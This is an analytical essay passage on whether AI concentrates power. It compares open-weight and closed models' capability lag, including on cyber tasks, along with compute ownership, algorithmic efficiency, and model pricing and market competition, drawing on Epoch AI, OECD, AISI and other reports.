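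Estimates of how far open models trail differ most between public and private tests. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and can train on similar ones, deliberately or not. In the first half of 2026, open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on eight private ones. Both gaps had been smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since. Epoch AI gives the difference between public and private results as one reason its own estimate of four months may be too low. Some of this difference may come from how the private tests are run, though. Testers often avoid sending their questions to Chinese companies and use other hosts, which sometimes serve a slightly broken version of the model.

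The models are also more uneven than a single average shows. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gathers results for Kimi K3, most of them from companies that sell models. K3 came first when developers voted blind on website code. It scored 88.3 on a test of work in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and under its standard formula a 92-point lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but it prominently reports K3's deficit on knowledge work.

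User reports can also differ from the scores. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast recorded two days after reactions to the launch began, reports that K3.1 Pro ranked about fourth on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but scored 20 points below Astra on a separate test of scientific computing. People who had tried K3.1 Pro gave Lambert mixed reviews. Cloutier and colleagues similarly admit that they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily tasks, even though Kimi K3 outscored it on the tests they chose.

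All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test. If a company has a stronger model that it hasn't released, the true gap is larger.

### The lag in hacking skills

Governments watch AI models' cyber skills closely because an open-weight model that can attack computer networks stays available to attackers permanently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag before a dangerous skill reaches open models as time for defenders to prepare.

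AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to have narrowed. AISI cautioned that it had few such networks, which makes the seven-month figure weaker evidence than the four-month one.

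AISI also cautioned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the next version, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. That could mean that the April jumps had reopened the gap, or only that Epoch, which published Barry's analysis, uses different tests from AISI.

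An open-weight model can be half a year behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes an October 2026 experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox. Mozilla's developers publish security fixes before the repaired browser reaches users. For six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to attacks that needed a single click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each.

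### The forecast of a zero gap on December 3, 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) discusses a chart that was then popular on social media. The chart showed open models' lag behind the frontier on Artificial Analysis's headline score, the Intelligence Index, shrinking steadily from the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on December 3, 2026, about six months after the article was written.

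The gap between open and closed models remained on the forecast date, the same day Raschka published his comparison. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open ones with 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Raschka used the Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions, so his comparison doesn't use exactly the same scale as the forecast. But K3.1 Pro had also launched behind three closed models on the Intelligence Index, and Ergo, the newest open model, scored lower than K3.1 Pro.

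Dborin did not believe the forecast himself. His title was a joke about what one chart can seem to prove. When he repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Open models went from 15 months behind to one or two in coding, but they fell slightly further behind on most of the other tests.

Cloutier and colleagues see a more optimistic trend. They divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks on a computer) and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Catching up took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the agentic era, it took 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months for GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

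That trend rests on three points, each measuring how long an open model took to match the first closed model of its era. By the time the updated R1 caught up with o1 in May 2025, OpenAI and Google had both released better reasoning models. Open developers could match each era's first model sooner and still remain just as far behind the current leader. The flat average that Dborin found is at least as well supported, since it rests on many more comparisons.

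### What a four-month lag is worth

The lag has therefore been fairly stable when measured in months. Time horizons published by the evaluation group METR show how large a capability gap that lag represents at different speeds of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

If open models are four months behind closed ones, the gap in what they can do depends on how fast time horizons are growing. If horizons double every 7 months, as METR estimated in early 2025, the best closed model's horizon is 2^(4/7) times as long as the best open model's, or about 1.5 times. If they double every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, the ratio is 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2. When the best closed model can handle a 12-hour task, the best open one would manage about 8 hours in the slower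 case and 5.5 hours in the faster one.

Both calculations assume that open models follow the same curve as closed ones, only later. Mozilla's report tests this with a simplified fit to METR's data. It finds that open models lag by 4.4 months and that their horizons double every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But METR's newer estimate for leading models is a doubling every 3.6 months. If open models kept doubling every 3.9 months, the gap would slowly widen. The two sets of figures cover different periods and partly different tasks, and small changes in either rate reverse the conclusion. A shared curve is a reasonable simplification, but nobody has shown that it holds.

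### Whether short leads keep power spread out

This record is among the diffusion camp's best evidence. In 2020 one company had the leading language model and another had the sole licence to it. By 2026 anyone could download a model better than every closed model of the previous spring. These six years fit well with Naam's argument that open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones and that no company has turned a lead into faster progress. They also fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread.

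Followers have also needed much less compute than leaders. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released in July 2025. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took little more than 1% as much compute to train. It marks the figure for Grok 4 as speculative, but even a large error would leave a large difference.

Those who argue that AI concentrates power can accept all of this and reply that the same four-month lag would give the leaders a much larger advantage if automated AI research sped up progress.

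The reply is persuasive for contests in which being best matters, such as attacking and defending networks. It is less persuasive for tasks of fixed difficulty. A model that can keep a small company's accounts does so equally well whether or not a rival model can design a drug. Most of what people now pay for probably consists of such tasks, and for these a delay of four months, or even ten, only postpones wide access. The same lag can therefore be harmless in the economy and serious in a conflict between states, and the two camps roughly divide along this line in the examples they choose.

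Another objection is that the supply of open models depends on a few companies. Almost all the leading open-weight models since the start of 2025 have come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, and occasionally OpenAI or Amazon. Each company decides model by model whether to publish the weights. Meta, which had been the main developer of open models for two years, kept its April 2026 flagship, Muse Spark, closed, though it later released an open-weight version. Alibaba published many of its Qwen models but kept the large Qwen3-Max for its own service. If a company stops publishing, its last open model falls further behind newer models every month.

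Outsiders would struggle to take over the development of open models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Anyone can adapt such a model, but only a well-funded developer can rebuild it or build its successor. Ahmed and Wahed's compute divide persists among open models, where a few companies can train a leading model and many more people can only modify one.

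According to Lambert, DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 have very permissive licences, but a company that wants to sell access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. Amazon's Ergo also has a revenue-sharing licence. These terms don't affect ordinary users, but they give the maker some control over the largest hosts. Hardly any court has tested them yet. Revenue from these licences may also fund the next model. In *Podcast #21* (2026), Lambert treats the success of revenue sharing as crucial to whether the new American open models last.

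Open weights still do a fair amount to disperse power, because they give customers such as the hospitals in the earlier example a real alternative to a closed company. This weakens the company's power over its customers, but it does much less to limit what a company or government can do with a model better than any open one.

### Lambert's position between the camps

Lambert wants open models to succeed but doubts that they will catch up. In February 2026 he put their lag at about six months and thought it by far most likely that the lag would stay between six and nine. He was surprised that it had not grown, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more compute, data and user feedback. He tentatively suggests that each further gain in performance may require multiplying the compute, so that a large advantage in resources produces only a small advantage in scores.

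Many followers keep up partly by training their models on the outputs of stronger closed ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced defences against it in the autumn of 2026. These would matter a great deal if distillation were the whole explanation, but Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks that people overrate it. Modern training relies heavily on practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. According to Lambert, the leading American companies pay enormous sums for new environments, and followers later buy similar ones for much less.

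That mechanism works best for coding, where there is plenty of public material and a computer can check the answer. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert expects closed companies to pull ahead in fields such as law, accounting and health care, where the data are private and millions of paying users show a company what its model gets wrong. Lambert concedes that the evidence up to then pointed the other way. The forecast deserves some caution because the gap had already stayed narrower than Lambert expected, but the private benchmarks and the results on professional work give it some support.

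He thinks money will decide the matter more than talent. He expected the Chinese developers to run into funding trouble first, perhaps by the end of 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows no sign of this, but on his timetable the effects would appear in 2027. He also expects governments and large companies to pay for open models once they see the risk of depending on a single supplier.

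Lambert is closer to the view that AI concentrates power than his advocacy of open models might suggest. He lists the fear of concentrated power among the reasons people want open models. Yet he thinks the most capable models will bring the biggest changes to daily life and to the world's power structures, and he expects those models to be closed. He expects open models to have their influence over decades, through scientific research and the adoption of AI outside the richest countries.

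## Who owns the chips and data centers

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs chips to run it, and a few companies design, make and own most AI chips. Both camps accept this but disagree about how much lasting power it gives those companies when the supply of chips is growing quickly and better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given task.

### From the chip designer to the data center

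Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. According to Stead and Hobbs, its chips made up 83% of the market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Its share of computing power is probably lower. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates, values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit, but values Google's own chips, called TPUs, at what Google pays the suppliers who help produce them. A share calculated this way overstates Nvidia's contribution to the world's computing power. The OECD reports an Nvidia share of 90% for 2023, but the two figures don't show that Nvidia's position has weakened, because the OECD's covers only graphics processing units (GPUs), which excludes Google's chips.

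Nvidia has no chip factories. According to Stead and Hobbs, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC manufactures chips for both Nvidia and its main American rivals, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC.

Ownership of the finished chips is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner. It holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, roughly three quarters of it in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

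Stead and Hobbs describe greater concentration, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone controlling more than two-thirds of the world total. This doesn't fit Epoch's data, in which Meta owned roughly 10% and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together owned about 61%, so the three without Oracle owned less than that. The three do dominate the wider business of renting out computing capacity of all kinds, with a 74% share in 2023 according to the OECD.

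The OECD cites capital spending of $400 billion in 2025 by the five largest American technology firms, and a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adds that this spending takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading data center construction. Few newcomers could raise as much, but the share of profits already being spent suggests that even the leaders can't increase their spending at this rate for long.

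Compute is also concentrated by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of it has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers, built by Huawei in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Owning, renting and using

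The companies that own the most compute are often not the ones that use it to build frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the database behind the 71% figure, lists rented chips under their owner. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hardly appear in it, although they are among the largest users of compute. Epoch has separately estimated how much compute each leading developer used at the end of 2025. Epoch measures compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated speed.

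| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | Perhaps just under 2 million | Google |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI lab | Perhaps 1 million | Meta |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | xAI |

The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are rough because Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising and recommendations. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers but also runs Google's own models for business users. Even so, the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and AI in areas such as images, biology and robotics.

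A company that rents chips controls what they do until the lease ends. OpenAI doesn't need Microsoft's permission to move rented chips from serving customers to training a new model. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, so an owner can't just take the chips back after a dispute. But when a contract ends, the owner can raise the price, choose another customer or keep the chips. Google is in an especially strong position because it rents chips to Anthropic and also builds models that compete with Anthropic's.

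Developers have less control over the chips when a cloud company sells access to their models from its own data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may be unable to shift those chips to research, even though it shares in the revenue. Epoch estimates that such arrangements made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

Companies that rent computing capacity can also bargain. OpenAI now also rents from Amazon and Google. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center that its competitor xAI had built for itself, and part of Colossus 2. xAI evidently had spare chips and too few customers, and preferred renting to a rival over leaving the chips idle. Nvidia depends on its customers too, since the four or five largest provide about half of its data center revenue, according to Epoch AI's reading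 of the company's disclosures.

Owning chips mostly gives control over who can build and run large models in later years, while leasing them gives control over what the chips do now. Current use matters more if the danger is that the head of an AI company will misuse a workforce of AI systems, and ownership matters more if the danger is that cloud companies will decide which developers survive. A government has power over both the owner and the lessee if the data center is on its territory, and most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

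Use of compute may also be concentrating faster than ownership. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In a simplified example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Soon after that, the two companies would run out of other people's chips to rent, and their growth would be limited by how fast the industry could produce more.

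More recent figures suggest that Anthropic is still growing at this pace. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

### A steady share of a growing total

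The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The total stock, which includes older chips, grew 2.6-fold in a year, as Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The 4.6-fold figure in the title is for the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed.

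Suppose the world starts the year with 100 units of compute, of which the five largest owners have 71 and everyone else has 29. If the total grows 2.6-fold and the shares stay the same, the five end the year with about 185 units and everyone else with about 75. Everyone else now has more compute than the five had a year earlier. But the gap between the two groups has also grown, from 42 units to 109.

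If the largest owners hold a share s and the total grows by a factor of g in a year, everyone else ends the year with more than the owners had at the start whenever g > s/(1 − s). With s at 0.71, g must be greater than about 2.45, so the result holds only narrowly. If the five largest owners held 75%, the total would have to more than triple.

Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, everyone else's share of compute fell from 37% to 29%. The amount they held still more than doubled, because the total at least tripled. It is therefore correct to say either that outsiders lost ground in these two years or that they gained a great deal of compute.

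The diffusion camp's argument depends mostly on how much compute an organisation has, rather than its share of the total. A university laboratory that needs 500 chips to screen possible drugs can do its work once it has them, however many Google has. Narayanan and Kapoor make this kind of argument when they say that cheaper hardware keeps lowering the cost of making capable models. If the compute needed for a good model becomes widely available, many organisations can make one, even if a few large companies own most of the world's chips.

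Those who argue that AI concentrates power stress each side's share of compute because power is partly relative. In a contest between two hackers or two armies, the side with more compute can try more attacks or check more defences, and doubling both sides' compute leaves it just as far ahead. Share also affects how much compute others can get. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, and thought demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. The laboratory may have to pay more for its 500 chips because much richer customers want them too, even in a year when the world's supply more than doubles.

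Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that ownership also matters because cloud companies set rules for their customers. In its terms of service, a company sets out what research it permits and when it can suspend an account, and customers with few alternatives must accept rules they had no part in making. Marciniak calls this private governance, and thinks the risk is greatest where the service is important and hard to replace, the company's decisions are opaque, and nobody can review them. Competition among AI models offers little protection if they all run on the same company's computers.

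The weakness of the argument from share is that the five owners compete for tenants rather than acting as one. A developer refused by Amazon can go to Google, Oracle or a smaller company such as CoreWeave. The combined 71% would translate directly into power only if the five acted together, or if a government made them do so. A single owner's share is a better guide to what that owner can do alone. Google's is the largest, at a quarter, which is enormous for one company but still leaves customers with alternatives.

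### How much better algorithms can replace chips

Owning chips would matter less if better methods could do the same work with fewer of them. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in model capabilities had come mainly from algorithmic progress. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, which was less than outsiders had typically estimated.

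Performing 10^26 operations in three months would take roughly 16,000 H100s using 8-bit numbers, or 32,000 using more precise 16-bit numbers, which halve the chips' speed. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, but chips seldom reach their rated speed, so this estimate assumes 40% of it. At $2 per chip per hour, renting the chips would cost between $70 million and $140 million.

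Many companies and most rich countries' governments could pay that. It is far below Cottier and colleagues' estimate of over a billion dollars for the largest training run by early 2027. Kaplan's disclosure doesn't refute that estimate, because it covers most of the year's Claude models and not necessarily the largest. Vladimir Nesov points out on LessWrong, under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, having used more. But the disclosure suggests that a company can get close to the frontier for much less than a billion dollars if it knows how.

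If methods count for more than chips, power may go to whoever has the best methods, and a company can keep those secret. But researchers can carry secret methods to a new employer or work them out independently, which the diffusion camp sees as an advantage over chips. The short lag of open-weight models, some of them trained with a tiny fraction of the leaders' compute, suggests that important methods don't stay secret for long. backslashN warns that many proposals for international agreements on AI would work badly if a small, unmonitored collection of chips were enough to train a dangerous model, because they rely on governments monitoring large collections.

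Methods and chips are also harder to separate than Kaplan's statement might suggest. As Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. Switching to it from an older design had the same benefit as using about 6 times as much compute in runs of around 10^15 operations, and about 28 times as much in runs of around 10^17. A laboratory that could afford only the smaller runs would therefore have gained less from copying the idea. Those runs were tiny by current standards, and it isn't clear how many recent improvements also depend on scale.

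Kaplan still thinks compute matters, and calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The arithmetic above helps explain how he can hold both views. A run that occupies 16,000 to 32,000 chips for three months would use only about 2% or 3% of the compute that Anthropic was renting at the end of 2025. Yet Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training, and the rest to serving customers. Much of the research share must pay for things other than the final run, above all experiments to find out which methods work. As Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), researchers without chips can't find out which of their ideas are good.

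Kaplan's evidence makes it less likely that the cost of a single training run will keep rivals out, which weakens one version of the argument that AI concentrates power. Another version is largely unaffected, because the evidence does not show that a company with few chips can discover the methods that make the run cheap.

### One copy or a million

The diffusion camp can also point to hardware that no cloud company owns. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer gaming graphics card matched the performance of earlier frontier models after a year or less. Epoch's ownership figures cover only data center chips, so these cards are on top of the 29% that everyone else holds. A person with a suitable card can run such a model without a subscription or a cloud company.

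Running a model on one's own machine gives real independence, which is enough for many purposes. A lawyer in a country under sanctions could keep a capable assistant on a desktop computer, and a journalist could search leaked documents without sending them to anyone. However, the finding is stronger evidence about access than about power, because it concerns whether one machine can run one model. An organisation that wants to run a million copies at once needs a data center or a great many graphics cards, and Forethought's fears about AI workforces are about organisations operating at that scale.

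Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If those agents were spread in proportion to the ownership of data center chips at the end of 2025, about 1.4 billion would run on the five largest owners' hardware. Many would work for customers rather than for those five companies, but the companies would decide, as leases came up for renewal, who could keep using agents on that scale.

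Chips for running models are already scarce. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In one example of the shortage, Moonshot paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3. Publishing the model's weights could help only where other companies had spare chips to run it.

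## Falling prices and the number of companies making models

Scarce chips have not stopped new companies from making models. The OECD brief counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and 453 models on sale, up from 22. Over the same period, the price of a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80%. The two camps disagree about whether the market will stay like this as it matures.

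The number of models is the least informative of these figures. The OECD's methodological note, *AIKoD data*, treats each combination of six characteristics as a separate model. These include the version, the number of parameters and how much text the model can read at once, so a company that releases one design in three sizes adds three to the total. The number of developers is harder to inflate. But the brief calls the market "highly oligopolistic", and nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

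### How the OECD finds the best deals

The brief also reports that the number of developers on the "economic frontier" rose from 2 to 8 in three years. A model is on this frontier if no other model offers equal or better quality for less money.

To find the frontier, the OECD needs one price and one quality score for each model. Makers charge separate prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, and the OECD assumes three tokens read for every one written. If reading costs $2 per million tokens and writing costs $10, the blended price is 0.75 × $2 + 0.25 × $10 = $4. Reasoning models also bill for hidden tokens they write before answering. With three hidden tokens for each visible one, the writing part of the price quadruples from $2.50 to $10, and the blended price rises to $11.50. (The note's formula, read literally, would make reasoning models look cheaper, so this example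 inverts the ratio to fit the note's stated purpose.) The quality score is a weighted average of results on four kinds of task, from high-school questions to novel problems.

The models in this example are invented. Model E goes on sale in June.

| Model | Quality | Blended price | On the frontier in January? | On the frontier in June? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | $10 | Yes | No, E is better and cheaper |
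| B | 70 | $4 | Yes | No, E is better and cheaper |
| C | 65 | $5 | No, B is better and cheaper | No |
| D | 50 | $0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 82 | $3 | Not yet on sale | Yes |

A model can stop being a sensible purchase even if its quality and price stay the same, because better and cheaper models come out. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025), the earlier study on which the brief builds, found that such models replaced 30% of those on the frontier each month. If that rate is steady, a model stays on the frontier for a little over three months on average.

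The frontier describes what is on offer, whether or not anyone buys it, so Model D would stay on it even with no customers. Eight developers on the frontier could therefore share the market fairly evenly, or one of them could have nearly all of it. The OECD says data on market shares are hard to obtain.

### How fast prices are falling

In the example, no maker changed its price, so an index that tracked each model's price would show no fall. But a buyer who needed a quality of 80 paid $10 in January and $3 in June. A quality-adjusted index is designed to measure this fall in the price of a given quality.

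The real market behaves much like the example. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that list prices of existing models fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while the quality-adjusted price fell by about 40% a year. The 40% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Half of the fall in the quality-adjusted price came in two months when important new models arrived, and that price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

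The OECD's figure, a fall of nearly 80% in 27 months, works out at about 50% a year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which gives heavily used models more weight, puts the annual fall at 71%. Researchers who track only the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score find much faster falls. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this price falls fivefold to tenfold a year, or by 80% to 90%. That estimate is right for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, but few buyers do. In the depreciation study, the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year, which suggests that they took most of the gain as better models.

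### Why a task can cost more when tokens cost less

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the task needs. If the price falls by the OECD's figure of 80%, from $10 to $2 per million tokens, a chatbot answer that takes 5,000 tokens costs 1 cent instead of 5. If the user instead gives the job to an agent that reads files, tries things and checks its work, it might take 500,000 tokens and cost $1. The 80% fall in price offsets a fivefold rise in tokens, but the agent in this example uses 100 times as many as the chatbot.

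Larger increases do happen. Vercel runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many different models, and it publishes monthly usage figures. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* explains that harder tasks often need more steps, and that training has taught models to make good use of longer outputs.

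The agent in the example also does more than the chatbot did, so it may be worth the dollar. For a task of fixed difficulty, the cost has probably fallen a great deal. In September 2026 Roodman and Bye of Epoch AI put the fall in AI's price at thirteenfold a year, and Zhu describes a related study by Emberson and Roodman that found the same rate for the cost of completing tasks. Zhu's own data do not establish that the cost per task, adjusted for quality, has fallen at all. But they can't refute the thirteenfold estimate, because they rely on token counts that testers measured once, in mid-2026, and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier.

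Those who expect AI to concentrate power can accept that last year's tasks are getting cheaper and still worry about the price of this year's hardest tasks. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. If the most valuable work needs millions of tokens from the best model, rich organisations will be able to buy far more of that work than others can.

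But competition can also bring down the price of the newest abilities. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models at one point cost 83 times as much per token as ordinary models, and two quarters later cost about half as much. It attributes the drop mainly to DeepSeek R1.

### Most of the money still goes to closed models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and took over 95% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. The data covered May to September 2025. Open-weight models cost about a sixth as much per token, weighted by use, and scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science, so price and quality alone do not explain the closed models' lead. The lower price does explain why open models had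 a smaller share of revenue than of tokens, since a fifth of the tokens at a sixth of the price comes to roughly 4% of the revenue.

Nagle and Yue also looked for cases in which a customer used a closed model although an open one scored higher and cost less. Moving all of that use to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70%. They estimate that doing the same across the whole market would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025. That estimate is shaky because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Benchmarks also don't measure everything a customer wants. Nagle and Yue suggest that trust in a brand, the effort of switching or reluctance to use foreign models may explain the choice, but they cannot separate these reasons with their data.

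OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the service attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, which would make the 80% an underestimate for the market as a whole. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) rejected OpenRouter as a measure of open-model use, partly because its figures overrepresent models that customers can't easily reach elsewhere. Services like OpenRouter also can't count the use of models that people run on their own machines.

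Open-weight models' share of tokens has grown a great deal since that study. The investor Tunguz found that they had the larger share on the same platform by June 2026. On Vercel's gateway, their share more than tripled between April and July, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a new high in August.

| Data | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
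|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, from Nagle and Yue | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel, from Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| OpenRouter, from Tunguz | Around June 2026 | 69% | Not given |
| Vercel, from Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel, from Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, from Constellation Research | August 22, 2026 (one day) | 62% | Not given |

Rows from different services are not directly comparable because their customers differ. Vercel's monthly figures also leave out some open-weight use, since they count only four Chinese companies serving their own models. But the claim that closed models have 80% of usage was out of date by the summer of 2026, at least on these platforms. Closed models still accounted for most of the spending in July, with about 91% on Vercel's gateway. Anthropic alone accounted for 65% of the spending and 30% of the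 tokens.

Open-weight models' share of spending more than doubled in July because customers adopted Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Open weights no longer guarantee a low price. Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. If good open models keep getting more expensive, their makers will earn more and customers will save less by using them.

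### Whether customers leave

The diffusion camp can point to how quickly companies and models lose the lead. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. The ten leading models in December 2025 had held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier. Shares changed just as fast on Vercel's gateway in 2026, where Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to about a quarter.

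On this reading, a company that raises its prices or imposes unwelcome rules will lose customers, and that risk limits its power over them. In July, three quarters of Vercel's larger customers changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. Vercel says that switching takes one line of code. But it sells the gateway that makes switching easy, so its customers are probably among the least tied to any one model maker.

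Demirer and colleagues found much less movement among individual firms. In any given month, more than half of the firms used a single model, and for most of the rest, one model accounted for over 90% of their use. Customers of new Claude Sonnet models came mainly from older Sonnet models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* concludes that, in general, demand for a new model seldom comes from a rival maker's users. A maker's share can therefore change quickly in a growing market even if few existing customers leave, because new customers and new uses go to other makers.

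In Demirer and colleagues' data, closed models changed price in only 0.9% of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open models. Many companies can host the same open model and undercut one another. Nagle and Yue counted 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3 and two for OpenAI's GPT-5. The makers of closed models compete mostly by releasing better ones, and in the depreciation study, an older model loses its customers while its price stays the same. Only companies that can build a better model can take part in this competition.

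### Competitive today, contestable tomorrow

A market is competitive if sellers are fighting for customers now, and contestable if newcomers could still challenge them later. Eight companies may compete fiercely in a market that will soon be closed to newcomers, and a single seller may treat its customers well because a rival could enter next month. The OECD's figures on developers and prices mostly describe competition, while its warnings are about contestability. It expects the risks to competition to intensify even though prices have fallen.

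By December 2025, Demirer and colleagues had counted 75 makers of open models and 10 makers of closed ones. The number of closed-model makers had not changed since April. The market for good, cheap models looks easy to enter, but few new companies have entered the market for the very best models, where most of the money is.

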